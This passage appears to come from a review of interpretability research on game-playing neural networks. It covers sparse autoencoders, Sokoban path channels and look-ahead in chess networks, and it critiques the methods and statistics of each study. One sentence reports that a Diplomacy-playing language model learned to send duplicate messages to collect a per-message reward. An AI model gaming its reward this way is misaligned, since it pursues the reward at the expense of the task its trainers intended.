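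Another check is to replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the agent play. We should compare its score with both the original score and the score when the layer's activations are fixed at their mean. If the agent barely needs the layer, like the maze agent that still solved mazes without one of its layers, a good score is weak evidence that the SAE's reconstruction is accurate.

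An SAE can also pass both checks without separating anything. If a layer has 32 channels and no negative activations, 32 latents can copy the channels. If the activations can be negative, 64 latents are enough, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each channel. The average number of active latents helps reveal copying, since a copied layer needs about as many active latents as there are active channels.

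We should also count *dead latents*, which never activate, and train several SAEs from different random starting weights. For each latent, we can look for a similar decoder direction in the other SAEs. A latent that appears in only one SAE may be an accident of training.

A latent that passes these checks still needs the same tests as a channel. We measure its precision and recall on new levels, then remove it by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original activations. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the latent, would also introduce reconstruction errors that could affect the agent's play.

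In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs for language models. They found that the latents that accounted for the largest share of activation were less interpretable than the others and more often redundant. An average interpretability score over all latents can therefore overstate how interpretable these latents are.

### Dead latents and the size of the dictionary

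In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on deep Q-networks. Some latents were readable, but many were dead. SAEs trained on the best networks tended to have a similar number of dead latents, which might mean that the number of remaining latents matches the "true" number of features needed for the task.

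The 2025 talk reports figures from an earlier stage of this work, on small networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. Across 24 networks, the number of dead latents was related to the quality of play ($R^2 = 0.33$). SAEs for the best networks had 400 to 550 live latents.

An $R^2$ of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained. The range of 400 to 550 latents also includes 512, the number of neurons in the network, so the SAEs may have partly copied the neurons. DuPlessie raises the related possibility that the networks have a strong bias against superposition. Doubling the dictionary size would be a good test. If about 450 latents still survived, that count would more likely reflect the game network than the SAE's settings.

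Live latents may not all be necessary, either. In one layer of OthelloGPT, Zhang reduced a dictionary from 820 live latents to 205 while keeping legal-move accuracy at 99.5%. (The thesis treats a high share of dead latents as desirable, because it suggests a compact dictionary.)

### Matching latents to known concepts

Games with simple rules let us check latents against concepts we already know. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), in which an agent sorts objects into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket. The researchers used two possible rules, and every shape has a different bucket under each rule, so the agent has to try a move and see whether the game accepts it. They first trained the agent to imitate scripted moves, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

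For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected all latents with at least 80% precision. They counted the concept as detected if any of those latents fired.

| Concept | Recall | Precision of the combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The combined precision is lower because the latents fire on different incorrect cases. Suppose two latents fire on the same 80 correct cases, but each also fires on 20 incorrect cases that the other does not. Each has a precision of 80%, but together they fire on 120 cases, of which 80 are correct, so their combined precision is 67%. Perfect recall is therefore less impressive when there are thousands of latents to choose from.

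The training method also made these results more likely. Tan and colleagues added a loss term for predicting the agent's action from the latents. The shape and the bucket are parts of that action, so this term directly pushed the SAE towards representing them. Training without it would show how much of the structure comes from the agent's activations alone.

One of the more interesting latents fires when the agent begins an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that works about half the time. This fits a strategy of trying one rule and switching if the game rejects the move. To test whether the latent contributes to that strategy, one could subtract it and check whether the agent tries a different first move.

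Zhang's thesis goes further in matching latents to exact rules. It studies a version of OthelloGPT trained on random games on a 6 by 6 board, so again there is no reinforcement learning. Each layer outputs 128 numbers, and each SAE has 8,192 latents. Decision trees use about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when each latent fires.

In the first layer, 35.8% of the latents had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99. One of these latents fires until someone plays on a particular square. In the sixth and last layer, only 6.8% of the latents had such a tree. The SAE for that layer was also hardly sparse, since it had an average of 256 active latents, twice the number of activations it was reconstructing.

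The thesis compares these scores with those of earlier decision trees for single OthelloGPT neurons, which had an $R^2$ of at most about 0.8, and attributes the difference largely to polysemantic neurons. But the earlier trees had to predict how strongly a neuron fired, while the new ones predict only whether a latent fires. The new trees can also be deeper and use more facts, and the board is smaller. To isolate the SAE's contribution, we would need to train the same trees on the same network's neurons.

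The high F1 scores may also depend on the sample. The thesis trained its trees on equal numbers of positions where a latent fires and where it doesn't. If the scoring used the same balance, the scores would overstate how predictable rare latents are. Suppose a latent fires in 1% of positions, and a rule holds in 99% of those positions and 1% of the others. The rule's F1 score is 0.99 on a balanced sample but 0.66 in ordinary play, where half of its positive predictions are wrong.

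### Latents in chess networks

Chess networks are a harder test because many of their concepts concern threats and plans. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. Poupart used an SAE to compare positions from good and bad continuations of a game, reserving some latents for the differences. A probe that used all the latents to tell the two kinds of position apart had an F1 score of only 0.578. Some latents seemed to represent ideas such as rook threats, but Poupart picked those examples by hand.

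In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had better results with a newer Leela network. They used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. Three chess players rated each unit from 1 to 5 for how consistently it responded. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, while ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

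The researchers also wrote rules for some of the latents and checked them against positions from real games:

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Position with a predicted value above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The labels are very accurate for pieces and less accurate for tactics. The last latent has a recall of 10%, so it misses 90% of the threats its label describes. Lin and colleagues think that such latents detect narrower patterns than their rules do, and that other latents in the network detect the remaining cases.

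They then tested several latents in a position where White had an immediate checkmate. Leela gave the winning move a probability of only 28.8% and a higher one to a pawn capture. Removing the first-layer latent for White's pawns at only one square, g2, raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, and deleting the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%. The close match shows that the network gets most of its information about this pawn through the latent. But the latent detects pawns perfectly in the first layer, so removing it is also nearly the same as editing the board.

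A more demanding test used a latent for squares that the opponent's rook defends. The researchers copied its activation to the square where White could give checkmate, as if the rook defended that square. The probability of the winning move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as expected if the network uses the latent to judge whether the square is safe to attack. The result would have been hard to predict from a wrong label, but it comes from only one position.

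Other researchers use known chess concepts to choose the dictionary. According to Lin and colleagues, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used SAEs to recover facts such as the locations of pieces. *Playing Dumb* (2026) follows the earlier paper's method for Maia-2, a network trained on human games. It compares dictionaries by how well their best latents match 93 labelled concepts, because a good reconstruction alone doesn't show that an SAE has captured the structure of chess. The chosen dictionaries have 16,384 latents each, so the best matches need another test on new positions.

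### A Heist agent with shared channels

In the Procgen game Heist, an agent collects up to three keys to open locks and reach a gem. The order is always blue, green, red and then the gem. Researchers trained an agent with five convolutional layers, like the CoinRun network, on unlimited levels to find out how it chooses between several targets.

They first let the agent walk through a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step, they made four versions of the screen that differed only in whether the object was the blue, green or red key or the gem. These *parallel rollouts* keep the agent's route the same, so any difference in activations must come from the object.

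The researchers found that the same channels were active for all four targets, with none reserved for a single target. The channels' average activation depended on the target, but the four averages rose and fell together over an episode, with correlations of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a.

These correlations are weaker evidence for a shared code than they seem. The four screens are nearly identical, so most of a channel's average activation comes from the walls and agent they share. Suppose that these contribute 10, 14 and 12 at three steps, and that the channel adds 2 whenever the key is blue. The averages are 12, 16 and 14 with the blue key and 10, 14 and 12 without it. They correlate perfectly, even though the channel only distinguishes the blue key from the other targets. A stronger test is whether the same channel has a different level for each of the four targets.

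The researchers then tried to change the target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. They used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm.

| Layer changed | Number added | Object collected | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

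The agent still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing at the largest offsets. An offset in layer 1a could make it choose the gem in 50% of trials.

The researchers explain this by *spatial gating*, their name for the negative activations described earlier. These activations mark the places the agent still needs to visit, and they rise as it collects the objects there. The average activation of one channel in layer 4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes it look as if the agent has already collected something, so the agent moves on to the green key.

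This explains the result for the green key in layer 4a, but not why a negative offset favours the red key, which the researchers couldn't explain either. In layer 2a, the red key needs a positive offset, so the layers don't share one simple scale of targets. The researchers acknowledge it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

The researchers' best evidence for spatial gating comes from setting activations to zero in three regions of the maze. The agent always went to the remaining region, although nothing blocked its way to the others. When they moved the objects around, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whatever was in them. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, unlike many values set by hand.

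This test shows that the agent uses the channels to decide where to go. Because the effect was the same for every object, the test doesn't show that the agent uses the channels' strength to identify which object is there.

### Did the SAEs miss the structure?

The shared channels could still have been polysemantic, with separate features for the four objects mixed together. To test this, the researchers trained five SAEs on each of layers 3a and 4a, with four times as many latents as the layer had channels. The reconstructions explained nearly all of the variance. When they replaced the original activations, the agent's performance was 99.6% of its original level for layer 4a and 102% for layer 3a.

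The latents behaved much like the channels. Their levels varied with the state of the game, and setting a single latent to different values by hand could make it substitute for several objects in attracting the agent. The researchers concluded that the shared code was a real property of the network and not a result of polysemanticity.

If the network represents four objects as four different strengths of the same direction, one latent can reconstruct all of them. Using four separate latents would not reduce the sparsity penalty, so a successful SAE would probably keep all four objects on one latent.

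But an SAE that just copied the channels would give the same result. These layers have negative activations, and copying the positive and negative parts of all 32 channels would take only 64 of the 128 latents. Copying would explain the excellent reconstructions and the similarity of the five SAEs equally well. We could test for it by counting how many latents are active at once, and by raising the sparsity penalty until copying no longer minimizes the loss. We could also add an artificial mixture of two known features to the layer and check that the SAE can separate them.

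Alternatively, the target's identity may depend on a pattern across several positions, which the SAE could miss because it processes only one position at a time. Linear probes that read a whole layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in layer 3a and 97.6% in layer 4a. The information is therefore present in both layers, but these results don't establish whether the network stores it in one place or spreads it over the screen.

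The intervention on single latents is also weak evidence of what the latents do in ordinary play, because most of the successful changes needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researchers acknowledge this and rely more on the zeroing experiment.

The conclusion shouldn't extend to the whole network, in any case. In layer 1a, five single channels identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. The network therefore begins with separate detectors, even if later layers share channels. (A linear probe on all of layer 1a scored only 20%. This is strange, because the probe had access to those same channels.)

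There is good evidence that later layers reuse channels for several targets, but the SAEs add little to it. The researchers note that they studied one game and one small architecture, mostly at a single point in training. Spatial gating persisted at other points, but the roles of individual channels changed. They suggest that their agent's having several goals may explain why they found nothing like the cheese channels of the maze agent, which had only one object to find.

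### Language models that play Diplomacy

SAEs can also help researchers study an agent's written messages. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. To learn how its play changed during training, they fed transcripts of the games to a different language model, for which an SAE with about 262,000 latents already existed, and looked for latents whose activity changed over time. The latents therefore describe the text of the games rather than the player's own neurons.

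One latent showed that the agent had started sending duplicate messages, which makes sense because it received a small reward for every message. Another showed that it had started writing duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward. The researchers confirmed both habits by searching the text directly.

To test whether people could use such findings, they turned latents, groups of related latents and summaries written by language models into hypotheses about training. Three experts judged whether each hypothesis was helpful. In a separate test, language models had to decide, with and without the hypothesis, which of two text samples came from later in training.

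| Source of hypotheses | Average helpfulness (experts) | Share that significantly helped the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.63 | 45% |
| Groups of latents | 0.85 | 90% |
| Written summaries | 0.90 | 21% |

The experts liked the written summaries best, but these helped least in the test. The researchers then gave 32 people a similar task using 18 hypotheses. Learning that the agent increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while learning that the agent switched to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Yan and colleagues conclude that even appealing latents can be "worse than useless" to people.

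One reason is that some of the sample pairs contained no foreign language, so people were looking for a clue that wasn't there. The study also collected only 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis, so the result for any one hypothesis is very uncertain. Still, the study gives good reason not to judge a latent by whether its description sounds helpful.

The researchers also put ten hypotheses from groups of latents into the instructions of an untrained player. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, with a reported $p$-value of 0.006. They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. But if the reported spreads are standard deviations, that $p$-value corresponds to twenty games in each group, and ten would give about 0.05. The improvement may be real, but confirming it would take more games. The experiment also doesn't show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

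### Different dictionaries for the same layer

A more general criticism is that a layer has no single correct dictionary. The titles of two papers reflect this criticism: *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, cited in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), and *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

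The number of latents in an SAE can change how well one of them detects a coin. Suppose that a coin gives activations of $(1, 0)$, a wall gives $(0, 1)$, and a coin beside a wall gives $(1, 1)$. An SAE with two latents can learn "coin" and "wall". With a third latent, it can also learn "coin beside wall", which reduces the sparsity penalty for that input from 2 to 1.41. The "coin" latent then doesn't activate for coins beside walls. If 95% of coins are beside walls, its recall as a coin detector falls from 100% to 5%, although the game network hasn't changed.

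Both dictionaries reconstruct the layer correctly, so we can't use reconstruction to judge which is better. Different starting weights can also lead to different dictionaries of the same size, because training may settle on any of several almost equally good solutions.

One reply is that the right dictionary depends on what we want to explain. Zhang and Wang argue that an SAE with too few latents has to merge or omit concepts, and one with too many produces dead or duplicate latents. On this view, we should choose the level of detail before looking for a dictionary that fits it.

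Another reply is that many findings about a particular latent don't require a unique dictionary. If subtracting a latent makes the agent run into buzzsaws, and suitable controls don't, the latent's direction matters to the agent even if another SAE divides the layer differently. Claims about a whole dictionary are more vulnerable to the objection. We should attribute a "true" number of features in a Ms. Pac-Man agent, or the absence of separate latents for Heist's keys, to the game network only if the result holds across different seeds, dictionary sizes and penalties.

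A third reply, from Zhang's thesis, is that small networks avoid some of the problem. Zhang's SAEs preserve OthelloGPT's accuracy almost perfectly, so latents that remain unreadable should reflect the network's own representations rather than poorly trained SAEs. However, another equally accurate dictionary could still have more readable latents.

We can also test whether an SAE does better than something simpler. Training the same kind of SAE on an untrained copy of the game network, as a control, shows how many readable latents come from the game's images alone. Single channels are another baseline. In the Sokoban agent, they matched the agent's actions better than SAE latents did, so we should score the channels before training an SAE.

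## Tracing a unit through the weights and over time

A unit may represent something that hasn't happened yet. In one Sokoban agent, for example, a channel is active at empty floor squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. We can learn what the channel represents by comparing its activations with the agent's later moves. To learn how the network computes and uses the channel, we can read the weights that connect it to other channels.

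### Reading a kernel between two channels

The filter for an output channel contains one small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, for every input channel. If we have already labelled both channels, the kernel shows how one affects the other. Here is a made-up 3-by-3 kernel (left), and what it adds to the output channel around a square where the input channel has a single activation of 1 (right):

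$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & -0.1 \\ 2 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 2 \\ -0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large weight is to the left of the centre, but the mark moves to the right because each output position applies that weight to its left-hand neighbour. The mark therefore appears in the output one step to its right.

We can test this reading by adding 1 to the input channel at one square in an ordinary game state. The total going into the output channel should rise by 2 one square to the right and change by at most 0.1 anywhere else. Setting the one large weight to zero should remove the effect. These changes in the total follow from arithmetic, so we need to test whether the output channel's activation changes too. It may not, because contributions from other channels could keep it switched off.

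A kernel like this can also connect a channel to itself in a network that repeats its computation. Suppose that each square keeps its own activation, adds its left neighbour's, and cannot exceed 1. A single mark then grows into a line:

$$(1,0,0,0) \to (1,1,0,0) \to (1,1,1,0) \to (1,1,1,1)$$

The Sokoban agent builds its plans in much this way.

### The Sokoban agent's path channels

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026) examines an agent trained for 2 billion steps on 10-by-10 boards. The agent solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

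The agent has a memory because the activations in its three main layers carry over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*.

Consider a channel for pushes to the right. The activations in this table are invented:

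| The square now holds | Activation | Next push from this square |
|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 0.8 | Right, in 6 steps |
| Empty floor | 0.0 | None |
| Box | 0.9 | Right, in 1 step |
| Box | 0.1 | Down, in 3 steps |

In a single frame, the channel looks ambiguous because both floor squares and boxes can have high or low activations. The pattern becomes clear once we know where the boxes went. Such channels are called *path channels*.

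They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 20 for box movement, 10 for agent movement, and 29 that combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, 8 represent the next move, 8 mainly represent the positions of targets, and 21 have no label.

To check the labels, they measured how well each channel predicted moves at different numbers of steps ahead. Some channels were accurate for up to about 10 steps, and others predicted moves further ahead. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel then stores the second push until the first is over, because the short-term channel for the first direction suppresses the short-term channel for the second.

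The researchers also used linear regression to predict each channel's activations, first from a square's current contents alone, then with future moves added. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| Channels | Present contents only | Future moves added |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Agent movement, including next move | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Several directions combined | 0.23 | 0.48 |
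| Targets, boxes and agent | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No label | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Future moves clearly help explain the activity of the path channels. But they help explain the unlabelled channels just as much as the combined ones, so the unlabelled channels may well hold part of the plan too. The regression also uses the present contents of only one square, so a channel that detected corridors where a box can only go right would also seem to predict the future. We need interventions to rule this out.

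Many channels are offset from the board by a square or two, so the researchers tried a range of shifts for each channel and kept the one that fit best. Without this correction, a kernel that only realigns two channels could be mistaken for one that moves a plan across the board.

### How the kernels build and prune a plan

The first two layers of the network only multiply and add, so the researchers could combine their weights with those of the next layer into one 9-by-9 kernel per channel that applies directly to the image. These kernels start a plan by activating a few squares near boxes and targets.

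Other kernels then extend the plan. For a rightward plan, a forward kernel copies activations one square to the right, starting at the box, and a backward kernel copies them one square to the left, starting at the target. The plan is complete when the two parts meet. *Turn kernels* copy activations into a channel for another direction. Their weights are smaller, so plans continue straight where they can.

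Real kernels are harder to read than the example. Each channel's activation $h$ comes from four quantities called gates, and each gate has its own kernels:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,j, \qquad h = o\,\tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

Because the gates multiply each other, a negative weight can raise a channel's activation. Some channels also mark a push with a negative number instead of a positive one. The forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels. Most individual kernels don't match these patterns exactly, although many contain a shifted version or one with an extra square or two.

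A plan has to stop at walls, where path channels receive negative activations. The extension kernels copy these just as they copy positive ones. Suppose that a kernel copies each square's right-hand neighbour, and that the last square is a wall, which stays at −1:

$$(1,1,1,-1) \to (1,1,-1,-1) \to (1,-1,-1,-1)$$

The plan disappears backwards from the wall until the deletion reaches a square where another route is possible, and that route can then grow. If two routes are possible at the same square, the short-term channels for their directions suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

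### Interventions on the plan

The researchers first erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current image. This reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Because erasing more channels should do more damage, they also tried erasing a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

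The label-based edits described earlier changed the agent's next move in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels. Probe-based edits had worked in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases. The difference for boxes is within the margins of error, so label-based edits were clearly better only for the agent's own movement. Edits to the next-move channels worked about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

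To test pruning, they found cases in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. When they made that activation positive, the plan no longer weakened in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because short-term channels also receive negative activations from competing directions. I think both figures overstate the evidence for pruning, because making the activation positive removes the pruning signal but also strengthens the plan through the same kernel. Setting the activation to zero would be a fairer test.

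Two other experiments tested predictions that would have been hard to make without reading the kernels. If plans grow one square at a time, the agent may choose short routes only because they connect first. The researchers gave it a starting memory with two partial routes, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. When the longer route was three squares short, the agent chose the shorter one. The test used only one level, but the result fits the explanation well.

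The other prediction concerned large boards, where plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new square gets 0.8 times the activation of the last, so only 11% is left after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises this factor to 0.96 and leaves 66%, while multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activation grows at every square. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the agent solved a level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares. At 1.4, its plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but these results come from its more detailed appendix.) Changing only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so other weights must contribute to long plans too.

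The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. The first network was therefore probably not a fluke, though all five have the same architecture.

### Reading the whole plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already found plans in a Sokoban agent of the same type, which they trained separately. They used probes to predict, for every square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. Adding activations from the eight surrounding squares barely improved the predictions, so the network stores this information at the square it concerns.

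The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. A single unit could not show this, because one arrow doesn't show whether a route reaches a target. The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before it acted, the decoded plan matched its later moves better with the extra ticks.

They then tried to change whole routes. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the direction of travel at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Redirecting a box worked 56% to 81% of the time. Random directions of about the same size worked 28% to 34% of the time for the agent and 4% to 32% for boxes. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of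 25 levels, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 200 independent levels.

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them. Their evidence for evaluation is mostly examples where the agent drops a blocked route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* supplies a mechanism for this. It also argues that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain why edits based on the probes worked less well. Still, the probe study shows that changing the plan can redirect the agent for a whole episode, not just for one move.

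### Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess networks are much larger, so researchers have traced only parts of them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela with 109 million parameters. This version is only indirectly a product of reinforcement learning, because it learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's search. They ran it without a search program, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

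Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its *attention heads* move information between squares, and each head computes a weight for every pair. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, a square that matters at the start only because of what will happen there two moves later.

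They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where White's second move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

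They also found an attention head that carries information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. Zeroing only the weight between those two squares, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could predict where the second move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. These results show that Leela sometimes looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions chosen to make this likely, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

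*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. Probes could only just detect the fourth, so it seems close to the limit. In positions with two roughly equal moves, disturbing the later part of one line often made the network favour the other, which suggests it considers both. But the heads involved differed between types of puzzle, and the one found earlier mattered more when checkmate was near, so its label describes only some positions. Cruz accepts that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

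A correct account of look-ahead may not predict the move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layer to the activations of each earlier layer to get a move. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer produced the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The network usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

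Sandmann and colleagues concluded that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. When they changed the activations in a late layer to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a separate set of ordinary puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change therefore seems to make the network better at attacking puzzles in general, as well as undoing the override.

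### How much of each network these studies explain

| Study | What it identifies | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | Labels for 75 of 96 memory channels | 78% of channels |
| Bush and colleagues | Two facts about each square, in all three layers | Not measured |
| Jenner and colleagues | 78 heads that follow the moves of a piece, and one that carries information back | At most 22% of 360 heads |
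| Cruz | Likely roles for two more heads | Under 1% of heads |
| Sandmann and colleagues | A shift towards safe play in late layers | Not measured |

These are the shares of parts that have a label, not the share of the computation that we understand. The 78 chess heads got their labels from the squares they connect, and they probably do other things too. Some of the Sokoban labels are vague. The researchers describe one combined channel as unclear, except that a single square in it seems to track value or time. They cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving it one square sometimes changes the plan. To simplify the analysis, they also mostly ignored part of the memory, even though removing it reduced performance by 21%.

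A better measure would be to replace the channels with values calculated from their labels and count how many levels the agent still solves. The OthelloGPT study did something similar with its decision trees.

The work is also labour-intensive. People inspected every channel and designed special levels by hand for a Sokoban network with only 96 memory channels. For the four additional networks, the researchers labelled channels automatically by how well they predicted moves. On the original network, these automatic labels matched the hand labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so the method is useful but its labels would still need checking. Other researchers are testing whether AI systems could do more of the work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists what an AI system would have to find to rediscover planning in a game agent, including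 representations of moves several steps ahead and plans that grow from both boxes and targets.
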